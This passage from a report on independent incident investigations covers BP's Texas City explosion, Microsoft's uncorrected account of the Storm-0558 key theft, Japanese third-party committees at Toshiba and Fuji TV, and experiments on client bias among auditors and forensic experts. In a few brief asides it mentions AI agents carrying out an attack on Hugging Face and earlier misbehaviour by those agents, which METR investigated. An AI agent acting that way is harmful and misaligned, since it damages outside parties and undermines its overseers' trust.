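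BP still chose the panel's members. Its chief executive, John Browne, appointed them in October 2005, according to Reliable Plant. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, led the panel. The ten others included a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, a union safety specialist and a former member of the CSB. The panel visited all five refineries, interviewed hundreds of people and surveyed the workforce.

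The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) published its 374-page report on January 16, 2007. The report mainly concerned process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks, as opposed to falls and other personal injuries. In a passage quoted by Izundu, the panel wrote that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of good process safety at its refineries. Injury rates can improve while alarms and pressure valves deteriorate. The panel also criticised Browne by name, concluding that process safety would probably have been better if he had led on it as visibly as he had on the environment.

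### Three answers about managers and money

The CSB approved its final report on March 20, 2007, after interviewing 370 witnesses and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. BP provided its documents and interviews voluntarily. The three inquiries differed most in how far up the company they looked for causes.

| | BP's investigators | Baker panel | Chemical Safety Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final report | December 2005 | January 2007 | March 2007 |
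| Main question | What caused the explosion? | How sound were safety management and culture at five refineries? | What caused the explosion, and who should change what? |
| Operators | Failure to follow procedures was a critical factor | Not asked to explain the explosion | Made mistakes amid fatigue, poor training and faulty instruments |
| Management | System causes, mainly at the refinery | Poor leadership on process safety, up to the chief executive | Failings "at all levels" of BP |
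| Budgets | Not one of the four critical factors | Too little information to say whether BP had deliberately withheld money | Cost-cutting left the refinery vulnerable |

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) was the most direct about money, concluding that cost-cutting by Amoco and then BP had left the Texas City refinery open to a catastrophe. BP acquired the refinery when it merged with the oil company Amoco, and soon afterwards ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending across its refineries, according to CBS News. The board's full report also describes repeated warnings to BP's managers. A 2002 study warned of a major accident, a 2003 audit described the condition of the site's equipment as poor, and one of the key risks BP recorded for 2005 was "Texas City kills someone".

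These warnings came from BP's own files, so the company could have reported much of this itself. Its investigators had started from the accident and worked backwards to the people and equipment involved. The CSB also asked why the equipment was so old and why earlier warnings had led to so little change. Dittrick (2007) reported in *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* that BP said it disagreed with parts of the CSB's report but did not elaborate.

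The CSB claimed that years of underinvestment had removed the protections that would have made overfilling the tower survivable. The physical evidence supports this, because the vent stack dated from the 1950s and several instruments that should have warned the operators did not work. However, the CSB did not prove that any particular budget cut caused the explosion, and a refinery with more money could still have overfilled the tower.

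### Why people trusted a panel that BP paid for

Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the CSB, acknowledged that BP had funded the Baker panel but called its work thorough, independent and credible (Merritt, in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*). She was not a neutral judge, since her agency had proposed the panel. The way the inquiry was set up is better evidence of its credibility than her praise. BP could not quietly drop the inquiry, narrow it or keep the results secret, because the CSB, a federal agency, had announced in advance what it should cover and who should read it. Panel members also had a reason not to be lenient, because they knew the CSB would soon publish its own findings about BP.

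The panel's criticism of the chief executive who appointed it also makes it more credible. BP promised to carry out the panel's recommendations, and by then the CSB had a public record it could use to hold the company to that promise.

But the panel could not tell the victims' families why the tower overflowed or who was responsible, because its assignment did not include finding the root causes of the explosion. It also could not determine whether BP had deliberately underfunded safety projects, though it did find that BP had not always provided the resources that strong process safety required.

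It also covered only the five refineries. In 2006 BP had serious trouble with corroded oil pipelines at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, and another set of consultants examined the company's management there. They found that the Alaska operation had been "under severe budget pressure from BP" and that managers treated their superiors' spending targets as fixed. Merritt (2007) told Congress that the causes were strikingly similar to those at Texas City. She relied on the consultants' work, not on a CSB investigation of the pipelines, but the comparison suggests that the problem extended beyond refining.

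The investigations took a long time. BP's first report came out eight weeks after the explosion, the panel's after 22 months and the CSB's after almost exactly two years. The panel's own work took about 15 months, longer than the CSB had asked for. The CSB made the delay less dangerous by publishing its most urgent findings within five months. Carrying out the recommendations took even longer. By March 2025, recipients had dealt with 25 of the 26 well enough for the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2025) to close them.

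### Microsoft's missing key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the Microsoft email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to certify that a login is genuine, and used it to forge logins. The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software allowed it to work for government accounts too. State Department staff noticed the breach first, using an activity log the department had paid extra for.

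Microsoft's customers badly needed to know how the hackers had got the key. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), a blog post of September 6, offered a detailed answer:

1. In April 2021 a system that signed consumer logins crashed and produced a "crash dump", a snapshot of what was in its memory.
2. A software fault allowed the key to remain in the snapshot.
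3. Staff moved the snapshot from an isolated network to one connected to the internet, where engineers could study the crash.
4. The hackers later took over the account of an engineer who had access to it.

Microsoft admitted that it had no logs showing the theft itself and called its explanation only the "most probable mechanism". But it presented the key's presence in the snapshot as a finding of its investigation. It also wrote that it had finished investigating and had corrected the faults involved. Customers could not check this account, just as readers of OpenAI's incident report on the Hugging Face attack could not check its claims about training.

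The Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of federal officials and private experts that advised the Department of Homeland Security, had announced its own review in August. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reported that Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. The company had worked out that such a leak was technically possible and then described it as if it had happened. Microsoft realised soon after publishing the post that it was inaccurate, and told the board in November 2023.

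### An error that stood for six months

Microsoft did not tell its customers about the errors. Early in the review, it told the review board that they were "not material". The board disagreed, reasoning that losing a key by unknown means is far worse than losing it by known ones, because the company cannot be sure it has fixed the weakness. Anyone who believed the September post would have thought Microsoft had found and fixed the leak.

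When the review board asked in writing about correcting a published mistake, Microsoft replied that describing how it was considering the matter would disclose attorney–client privileged information. This may have been legally sound, since the company had presumably taken its lawyers' advice on what to publish. But Microsoft was now using the privilege to withhold a discussion about whether to leave a known mistake uncorrected, which has little to do with finding out how a break-in happened.

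On March 12, 2024, after repeated questions and eight days before the date on the review board's report, Microsoft added a correction to the top of the post, acknowledging that "we have not found a crash dump containing the impacted key material". It also withdrew its explanation of the software fault, saying the fault had affected whether a snapshot could leave the secure network rather than whether the snapshot could contain the key. Microsoft said its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let the key out and that the hackers had reached it through the engineer's account. To its credit, it left the original text below the correction, so readers can compare the two.

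Without the review board, the original explanation might have stood much longer. Outside researchers had found gaps in Microsoft's earlier posts, but they could not have known that the company had no such snapshot. That admission had to come from Microsoft, and the board was entitled to ask for it and raised the subject more than once.

However, the review board knew about the error for about four months before telling the public in its final report. Until then, it pressed Microsoft only in private, whereas the CSB had published early findings about Texas City during its investigation. Like METR, the review board depended on companies' goodwill, so it had a reason to be discreet. But Microsoft's customers were using the mistaken account to judge their own risks, and a short public warning in November would have helped them.

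### What the review board could and could not find out

The review took seven months from its announcement to the final report, much less than the CSB's two years. The review board could compare Microsoft with its competitors, which an investigator working for Microsoft would have found difficult. It interviewed Google, Amazon and Oracle and learned that other cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft had been replacing its consumer keys by hand, but stopped replacing them in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic system to take over and no alert for keys that were too old. The review board concluded that the break-in "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

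The board also heard from the victims. Microsoft first gave the Commerce Department June 21 as the date the hackers reached the department's data, but logs the company supplied later showed that they first had access on June 6. An account based only on Microsoft's early statements would have missed two weeks of spying.

The review board never established how the hackers obtained the key. Microsoft had pursued 46 hypotheses and was still investigating nine months after the discovery. The necessary logs no longer existed or had never existed, so the board recommended that cloud companies keep logs of access to such keys for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

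The review board could not issue subpoenas, and it thanked the organisations that spoke to it for their "voluntary participation". Its leaders praised Microsoft for cooperating fully, so a subpoena would probably not have revealed how the hackers got the key. It might have produced internal messages about the decision to leave the September post uncorrected, although not the lawyers' advice. The lack of subpoena power would have mattered more if the company had declined to take part.

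Critics also objected that people from the technology industry were judging companies that might be their rivals or customers. Eight of the twelve members who worked on the Microsoft review were federal officials. The other four included employees of Verizon and Truist Bank. The deputy chair, Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded CrowdStrike, which competed with Microsoft in security software and briefed the board for the review. He had since left the company to run a policy institute.

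The government members had conflicts of their own. The FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, all gave evidence to the review board and had officials on it. Those officials would have found it awkward to criticise their own agencies' response.

These conflicts do little to weaken the finding about the crash dump, since Microsoft itself confirmed the error. They weaken the comparison with other cloud companies more, because it rests largely on what those companies told the review board about their own systems, and they had a commercial interest in looking safer than Microsoft.

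### After the review board

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory boards, including the Cyber Safety Review Board and a separate board on AI safety (Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025)). The acting secretary's memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The review board had been investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks and never finished. The CSB is harder to abolish because Congress created it by law.

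Barnabi reported in *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* that senators including Mark Warner asked the department to restore the review board. Greene (2025) argued in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* that the administration should keep the basic structure and improve it.

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. It would have five Senate-confirmed members, its own technical staff and subpoena power (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Those terms would address the main complaints about the old board. In November, a bipartisan group proposed its own cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).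 Neither proposal had become law by the end of that month, nearly two years after the government dismissed the old board's members, who had caught Microsoft's error.

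## Japan's third-party committees: published rules and public grades

BP and Microsoft both published flawed accounts of their own incidents, and government boards had to correct them. Japan has tried to make the company's own investigation more reliable. When a scandal breaks, the company often appoints a third-party committee of mostly lawyers, sometimes with accountants or other specialists. Fukui (2021), in *Third-Party Committees and the De Facto Power of Soft Law*, explains that companies set up these committees by contract, not under a statute, and considers them unique to Japan. The Powers committee did a similar job at Enron but had no published rules to follow.

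### The bar federation's rules

The Japan Federation of Bar Associations, to which all the country's practising lawyers belong, issued guidelines for these committees in July 2010. The next month, the lawyer Tadashi Kunihiro presented them at a workshop for Japan's financial regulators. His paper, *Third-Party Committees and Capital Market Discipline* (Kunihiro, 2010), quotes their central principle, which is that a committee investigates on behalf of all the company's stakeholders and publishes its results to them. An American law firm, by contrast, works for its client. The main rules are:

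1. **Membership.** A committee normally has at least three members. Nobody with an interest in the company may join, which rules out its regular legal advisers.
2. **Scope.** The committee agrees the scope with the company, but can later widen it on its own judgement if it explains why in the report. It should look into motives, similar cases, internal controls and corporate culture as well as the misconduct itself.
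3. **Findings.** Members need not meet a courtroom standard of proof. They may report a suspicion if they state how strong it is.
4. **Drafting.** Only the committee writes the report, and it must include facts that are damaging to the current management.
5. **No preview.** The committee does not show the company any part of the report before submitting it.
6. **Evidence.** The committee, not the company, controls the material it has collected.
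7. **Cooperation.** The company should order its staff to cooperate. If it obstructs the work, the committee can describe this in the report.
8. **Publication.** The company should release the report promptly. If it withholds anything, it should give a specific reason, such as privacy or a criminal investigation.
9. **Pay.** Lawyers should normally charge by the hour. The federation discourages success fees, and also fees that mainly buy the use of a famous lawyer's name.

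The ban on previews removes one way to catch errors. OpenAI's comments on METR's drafts led METR to correct errors, but also to change its emphasis and tone. A Japanese committee that follows the guidelines avoids that pressure but has to catch its mistakes in other ways, such as checking particular facts with witnesses.

The company still chooses and pays the members, and it can ignore the guidelines because they do not bind even the federation's own lawyers. Fukui points out that this makes it harder to distinguish third-party committees from internal inquiries run by management.

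The Tokyo Stock Exchange has encouraged companies to follow the guidelines but has not required them to. By 2013 its guidance on false accounting referred companies to the guidelines, and some committees had begun stating in their reports that they complied, according to the Japanese Institute of Certified Public Accountants (2013). In 2016 the exchange's regulatory arm issued its non-binding *Principles for Responding to Corporate Scandals*. The principles recommend that companies consider a third-party committee when there are serious doubts about management or internal controls, and that they take care over the members' independence, including how they select them. They also warn companies not to use the form of such a committee to make a superficial inquiry look objective.

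### Grading the reports

In 2014 a group of lawyers, academics and journalists led by the lawyer Hideaki Kubori set up a private committee to grade published reports. The members choose a report, then each member grades it from A to D, or F for a fail, and publishes the reasons under their own name. They consider the investigators' independence and expertise, the time and staff available, the scope, the depth of the fact-finding and the analysis of causes. They also ask whether the recommendations would work, whether the report deals properly with executives' responsibility, and how closely the investigators followed the bar federation's guidelines.

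The raters have rarely given an A, and have repeatedly complained about investigators who accepted a narrow scope from the client or blamed a vague "corporate culture" without explaining what senior managers did. Investigators who want more of this work have some reason to avoid a public F from fellow specialists.

However, the raters see only what the company has published. They can notice an unexplained gap in a report, but they cannot tell whether investigators missed an email, and they cannot assess a report that stays secret. They are also not entirely detached from the guidelines they apply, since Kunihiro, who sits on the rating committee, helped write them. The grades are therefore poor evidence on whether committees that follow the guidelines get more of the facts right. A better test would compare many reports with what courts and regulators later established. A small version of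 that test is possible with Toshiba, the Japanese electronics and engineering company, because investigators examined it repeatedly.

### Toshiba's accounts, 2015

In early 2015 a whistleblower told the authorities about accounting problems at Toshiba, and in February Japan's securities watchdog ordered the company to report on them. Toshiba set up an internal committee and then, in May, a third-party committee under the bar federation's guidelines. Financier Worldwide's *Toshiba* reports that two lawyers and two accountants, led by the former prosecutor Koichi Ueda, interviewed more than 200 executives and employees.

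The committee's 334-page report found that Toshiba had overstated its profits by ¥151.8 billion, about $1.2 billion, since 2008 (Smith, 2015, *Toshiba just lost its CEO to a huge accounting scandal*). This was about a third of its pre-tax profits over seven years and three times what the company had first suggested (Aronson, *Lessons from the Toshiba Scandal*). Top executives had set profit targets, called "Challenges", that the divisions could not meet honestly. The computer business, for example, temporarily raised its profits by selling parts at high prices to friendly companies at the end of a quarter. The chief executive and his two predecessors resigned.

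The committee had examined four areas of accounting: long-term power projects, computer parts, operating expenses in the television business and the valuation of semiconductor stock. The power projects included some American nuclear work, but the committee did not investigate whether Toshiba was overvaluing Westinghouse, the American nuclear company it had bought for $5.4 billion in 2006. Shareholders who sued in the United States alleged in their *Amended Complaint* (2016) that Toshiba had concealed at least $1.3 billion of losses in Westinghouse's value.

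Critics soon noticed the gap. The FPCJ, a Japanese press centre for foreign journalists, summarised two magazine articles from that autumn. In one, the lawyer Nobuo Gohara argued that the committee had completely missed the root of the problem, and in the other, the journalist Hiroshi Kawabata traced the scandal to the purchase of Westinghouse. The rating committee published its grades in November. None of its eight members awarded an A or a B, and three failed the report. Members objected that the report omitted Westinghouse and did not assess Toshiba's auditor, an Ernst & Young affiliate. Regulators fined the auditor ¥2.1 billion the following month.

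Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017, and Toshiba nearly did too. The collapse makes the committee's 2015 report look worse than it was, because much of the loss came from a construction company that Westinghouse bought five months after the committee finished. But an inquiry into Westinghouse's value might have shown investors how weak the business already was, and perhaps discouraged Toshiba from the purchase.

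The four areas were also too narrow to capture the full misstatement. Toshiba eventually cut its past pre-tax income by ¥224.8 billion, according to *Toshiba Accounting Scandal Highlights Issues in Corporate Governance*, about 50% more than the committee's figure. The committee's findings were largely right within its scope, but the guidelines did not stop Toshiba from proposing a scope that left out its riskiest asset. The committee could have asked for a broader scope, but it had about ten weeks and extensive fraud to document.

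### The 2020 shareholder meeting: Toshiba's own inquiry

Toshiba survived by selling shares to foreign funds, which soon clashed with its managers. At the annual meeting on July 31, 2020, shareholders rejected the directors nominated by Toshiba's largest shareholder, the Singapore fund Effissimo. Press reports then alleged that an adviser to Japan's industry ministry had pressed Harvard Management Company over how it would vote. The company, which invests Harvard University's endowment, had cast no votes at the meeting.

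In September Effissimo asked Toshiba to set up an independent third-party committee, and the board refused. Junji Ota, who chaired Toshiba's audit committee of outside directors, later explained that no shareholder had reported specific pressure to the company. He said the board also thought the inquiry Effissimo wanted, under the bar federation's guidelines, would have no clear limits and cost too much.

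After more press reports, the audit committee hired the law firm Nishimura & Asahi on January 22, 2021. The firm investigated whether Toshiba had been involved in any improper interference by the adviser with the Harvard fund's vote. Its lawyers interviewed three executives and searched their email from April to August 2020 for terms such as "Harvard", "Effissimo" and the names of ministry officials. At the audit committee's request, they then searched the same mailboxes for the names of other shareholders. On February 17 they reported that they had found no sign that the adviser had improperly pressured the fund or that Toshiba had been involved in any such pressure.

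The audit committee had itself written to the Harvard fund, which replied on February 9 that somebody had approached it shortly before the meeting. The fund called the timing and content of the approach highly inappropriate and said it had therefore decided not to vote. It did not name the person or answer two further letters. The audit committee nevertheless told the board that it saw no need to investigate further. A June 2021 disclosure by Toshiba includes the committee's opinion and the law firm's reports.

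### Investigators elected by shareholders

Article 316(2) of Japan's Companies Act allows a meeting called by shareholders to elect people to investigate the company. Effissimo, a Toshiba shareholder, demanded such a meeting and proposed three lawyers from different firms. All of Toshiba's directors (2021) opposed the proposal except those who stayed out of the vote as a legal precaution. Shareholders and the firms that advise them on voting had criticised the company's own inquiry as perfunctory, according to Japan Today's *Toshiba shareholders vote for independent probe into investor pressure* (2021). On March 18 the shareholders elected the three lawyers, Yoji Maeda, Takashi Kizaki and Takao Nakamura.

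Effissimo had put the engagement terms into the resolution, using language close to the bar federation's guidelines. The investigators would take office without needing a contract with Toshiba. Employees could not refuse their requests for documents or information, and the investigators would report any obstruction. They could widen the investigation if they explained why, and they had to publish their report within three months. Toshiba would pay reasonable costs, and Effissimo would cover anything Toshiba refused to pay.

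| | Nishimura & Asahi | Elected investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose them? | Toshiba's audit committee | Shareholders, on Effissimo's proposal |
| Main question | Did Toshiba take part in improper interference with the Harvard fund's vote? | Was the 2020 meeting conducted fairly? |
| Time | Under four weeks | Twelve weeks |
| Interviews at Toshiba | Three executives | Nine current and former officers and employees |
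| Outside sources | None interviewed | Information from shareholders, voting advisers, the ministry and others |
| Email | Keyword searches of three people's existing mail | Seven people's mail, including old server backups |
| Publication | Four months after completion | On completion |

The investigators' forensic contractor loaded 778,227 emails and attachments and narrowed them to 66,662. Software ranked these by importance. The lawyers read those ranked highly, and the contractor's staff read the rest. The mailboxes included Ota's, so the investigators could examine the audit committee's conduct as well as the executives'.

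In their report of June 10, 2021, Maeda, Kizaki and Nakamura (2021) concluded that the meeting had not been conducted fairly. They found that Toshiba had worked virtually as one with industry ministry officials to make Effissimo withdraw its nominees, and had tried through them to influence another fund, 3D Investment Partners. Five days before the meeting, on July 26, a Toshiba executive told a ministry official that the best outcome would be for the Harvard fund to back management and oppose Effissimo, and the second best for it not to vote. He then told Toshiba's chief executive that the ministry's adviser would negotiate with the fund that night to seek one of these outcomes. The investigators inferred that Toshiba had in effect asked the adviser, through the ministry, to change the fund's vote.

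The investigators rejected several of Effissimo's suspicions, although Effissimo had selected them. They found that Toshiba had not known about or taken part in the failure to count 1,139 voting forms that had arrived on time. They did not conclude that the adviser had threatened the Harvard fund, because their evidence for this was second-hand. They also calculated that Effissimo's strongest candidate would still have lost with the fund's support, receiving about 47% of the vote instead of 44%.

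Their evidence was also incomplete because they could not compel outsiders to talk, and the ministry official at the centre of the affair declined an interview. The industry minister, Hiroshi Kajiyama, said he had to doubt the report's facts and refused to investigate his officials, according to Jiji Press (2021). But he acknowledged that the ministry had approached Toshiba and defended this as natural, given the company's importance to the nation.

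Toshiba accepted the criticism, and later that month shareholders voted out the chairman of its board. The company then appointed a Governance Enhancement Committee (2021), which included outsiders, to examine causes and responsibility. In November the committee concluded that the executives had acted unethically but had not broken the law.

### Two conclusions from many of the same emails

The elected investigators succeeded partly because they searched more email, but Nishimura & Asahi had already found much of the important evidence. Its lawyers had questioned the three executives about roughly 40 emails. One, from May 2020, proposed letting the ministry pressure Effissimo for a while and then having the ministry itself suggest a compromise to the fund. Another was the message to the chief executive about that night's negotiation with the Harvard fund.

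Ota had read all the emails that the firm reviewed. When the investigators showed him some of them, he acknowledged remembering the lurid language. He said he had limited the inquiry to the Harvard fund because that was what the press had reported. The investigators thought this was a fairly reasonable place to start, but argued that the audit committee should have acted once it came across signs of other misconduct.

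They observed that the law firm had uncovered a lot in a short time, but that the narrow question it addressed made the conclusion look reassuring. They thought this would not normally happen unless the client wanted it. They also doubted the choice of firm, because it regularly advised Toshiba's executives. Ota had relied on an internal barrier between those advisers and the lawyers on the inquiry, but that barrier did not remove the firm's interest in keeping its client.

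In March 2021 another member of the audit committee wrote to Ota that the law firm's conclusion was correct, but that publishing its report would expose Toshiba's close relationship with the ministry and would not be in the company's interest. Toshiba kept the report secret until June 21, when the elected investigators had already made the main facts public. In a case study of the affair, Higuchi regards the inaction of Toshiba's Japanese outside directors, who knew about the pressure, as one of its serious causes.

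Someone who had seen only the conclusion in February would have had no reason to suspect any of this. If the full report had been published, shareholders could have noticed the contrast between its narrow conclusion and the contacts with the ministry that it described. The bar federation's publication rule might therefore have helped even if Toshiba had kept the same firm and the same question.

### What makes companies follow voluntary rules

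Advertisers put pressure on the broadcaster Fuji Television, as shareholders had on Toshiba, when it faced a scandal in January 2025 over a star presenter's treatment of an employee. Fuji's president first announced an inquiry without committing to the bar federation's guidelines. Companies pulled their commercials, and within a week Fuji and its parent had agreed to a committee that followed the guidelines. On March 31 the committee reported that the presenter had committed sexual violence connected with the employee's work, and it severely criticised the executives who had handled the matter.

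The presenter's lawyers disputed the finding and asked for the evidence, but the committee refused to hand it over. The guidelines give a committee control of its evidence partly to protect witnesses from the company, but this also makes it hard for an accused person to challenge a finding that may end a career. The committee's freedom to report mere suspicions makes this even harder. In a newsletter that April, Kimeda, Inami and colleagues (2025) urged people debating these committees to consider what role each one serves and what rules suit the case. They work at Nishimura & Asahi, whose clients would benefit from more flexible rules, but the point about fairness is a good one.

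### Which rules could work elsewhere

Some of the Japanese rules would make it harder to claim attorney-client privilege under American law. A law firm that claimed to be investigating on behalf of all stakeholders would weaken its argument that it was there to give one client legal advice. Giving the committee control of the evidence would raise a similar problem, because the privilege belongs to the company. Japan has no equivalent of broad American discovery, in which opponents in a lawsuit can demand each other's documents, so its companies risk less by publishing. Fukui notes that Japanese lawyers start to worry about privilege when a scandal could lead to lawsuits in a country that has discovery.

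Shareholders can elect investigators only if company law allows it, and the result depends on who owns the shares. Germany also allows shareholders to appoint special auditors. At Toshiba, foreign investors held more than 60% of the votes, and the alleged wrong was against shareholders themselves. At a frontier AI developer, however, founders, a foundation or a few early investors may control the votes, and the people harmed by an AI agent may own no shares. Shareholders might also oppose an inquiry that could reduce the value of their investment.

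An AI developer could adopt most of the other rules through a contract alone. It could let its investigators widen the scope, write the report without showing it to the company, and record any obstruction. It could also agree to pay them by the hour and give specific reasons for anything it withheld. Under those terms, METR could have followed the evidence from the Hugging Face attack back to the agents' earlier misbehaviour, although OpenAI would still have controlled access to the records.

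Public grading would not need a law either, only published reports and qualified people willing to criticise them. Such people may be harder to find for AI investigations than in Japan, where many lawyers and accountants can judge an inquiry into false accounts. Few people outside the AI companies know how to investigate an AI agent's behaviour, and many of those who do depend on the companies for access or hope to work with them.

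## Experiments on whether the paying side changes an expert's findings

Toshiba's law firm and the investigators its shareholders elected read many of the same emails and reached very different conclusions. The two teams had different clients, but also different questions, deadlines and access, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from the client. To isolate the client's effect, researchers have to give similar experts the same task and change only whom they work for. They have done this, or something close to it, with pollution auditors, forensic psychologists and accountants, but apparently not with law firms.

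### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution three times a year and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could bar auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

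Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, less than it usually cost to take the required samples, so some auditors probably weren't taking them.

The economists worked with the regulator in 2009 and 2010 to test a different system. Their experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly selected 233 for the new system and left 240 under the old one.

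| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | None that auditors expected | Independent engineers repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for more accurate auditors, in the second year only |

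Late in the second year, engineers also made surprise checks at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, with 73% just below it. The engineers found that 59% were over the limit. Auditors seem to have invented readings that narrowly complied, perhaps because very low ones would have attracted attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while the engineers found only 14% there.

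About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) The clearest reductions were in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

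### Which change did the work?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment cannot show how much of the result came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plant and how much came from higher pay, repeat checks and rewards for accuracy. They had too few plants to test each change alone, and some changes might not have worked alone. For example, paying auditors from a central pool would not have stopped plants from picking lenient auditors if plants still made the choice, and an auditor whose readings nobody checked could have taken both the higher fee and a bribe.

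Reported pollution in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, just as the rewards for accuracy began. Audit firms that had recently faced a repeat check also reported more accurately at plants under the old system. These patterns suggest that the rewards and repeat checks may have improved reporting, but neither pattern comes from a randomised comparison, and something else could have changed at the same time.

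An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Mayors appointed their own municipalities' auditors until a 2011 reform required auditors to be drawn at random. According to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, the reform's other provisions took effect immediately, but each municipality switched to random selection only when its current auditor's term expired. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) could therefore compare municipalities that had switched with those that had not.

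Vannutelli found that appointing auditors at random led to lasting improvements in municipalities' budget surpluses and debt repayments, especially where auditors had been most at risk of capture by the mayor. She did not measure the accuracy of the audits, but the result suggests that the power to appoint auditors has an effect of its own.

### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

Unlike an auditor who knowingly invents a pollution reading, most forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess offenders for the courts, believe they are meeting their ethical duty to be impartial. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested that belief by deceiving 108 of these experts.

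The researchers offered experts free training in two common tools for assessing offenders. In return, the experts agreed to come back a few weeks later to score case files for pay. A lawyer met each of them for about 15 minutes, claiming to act for the prosecution with half of them and for the defence with the rest. The experts then scored the same files, which described real sex offenders. Only four guessed that the job was not genuine, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

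One tool, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), requires the expert to judge traits such as lack of remorse. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the main offenders about three points higher, on average, than experts who thought they were working for the defence. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's expert gave a score more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary scoring error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%.

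The effect was smaller on the Static-99, a more structured tool that leaves less room for judgement. The widest gap between the two groups in any comparison was 0.85 standard deviations, which is a lot for a short conversation with a lawyer. But Murrie pointed out in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert's scores were biased.

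The gap is wider in real trials. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* reports average PCL-R scores of about 24 from prosecution experts and 18 from defence experts for the same people. One possible reason is that lawyers choose their experts and experts choose their cases. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Nine per cent would work for the defence but not for the prosecution, and on average they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for either side. Murrie's experiment excluded this kind of selection, so it may understate the difference between experts chosen by their clients.

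Experts who use structured tools still choose how to present the result. In a survey of 109 experts, those who usually worked for the defence preferred to report Static-99R scores in the ways that conveyed the lowest risk, according to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*. A law firm has similar freedom when it chooses the standard for judging an executive's conduct.

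Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 people trained in psychology an ambiguous case of alleged child abuse and told each of them that they were working for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The three groups' ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly. But participants working for the defence put slightly more emphasis on evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

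More than half of the participants were still students, so this was a weak test of professional loyalty. The same article describes two earlier teams that tried to induce the bias with identical materials, and only one succeeded.

### Auditors who believed their own judgements

Accountants' work is closer to a corporate investigation. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, and the second group 21%.

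This gap is modest, but the auditors had reasons to be careful. They had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias", they had no real client to please, and they had all recently moved from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, after that firm shut down.

The researchers then tested whether people know when they are favouring a client. They recruited 112 members of the public to play buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a company. Each agent gave a public valuation of the company and then a private one that clients would never see, with a $3 bonus for coming close to the figure set by impartial experts. The private valuations were biased too, so the agents apparently believed what they had told their clients. The bonus was small, but the agents had nothing to gain by skewing their private valuations.

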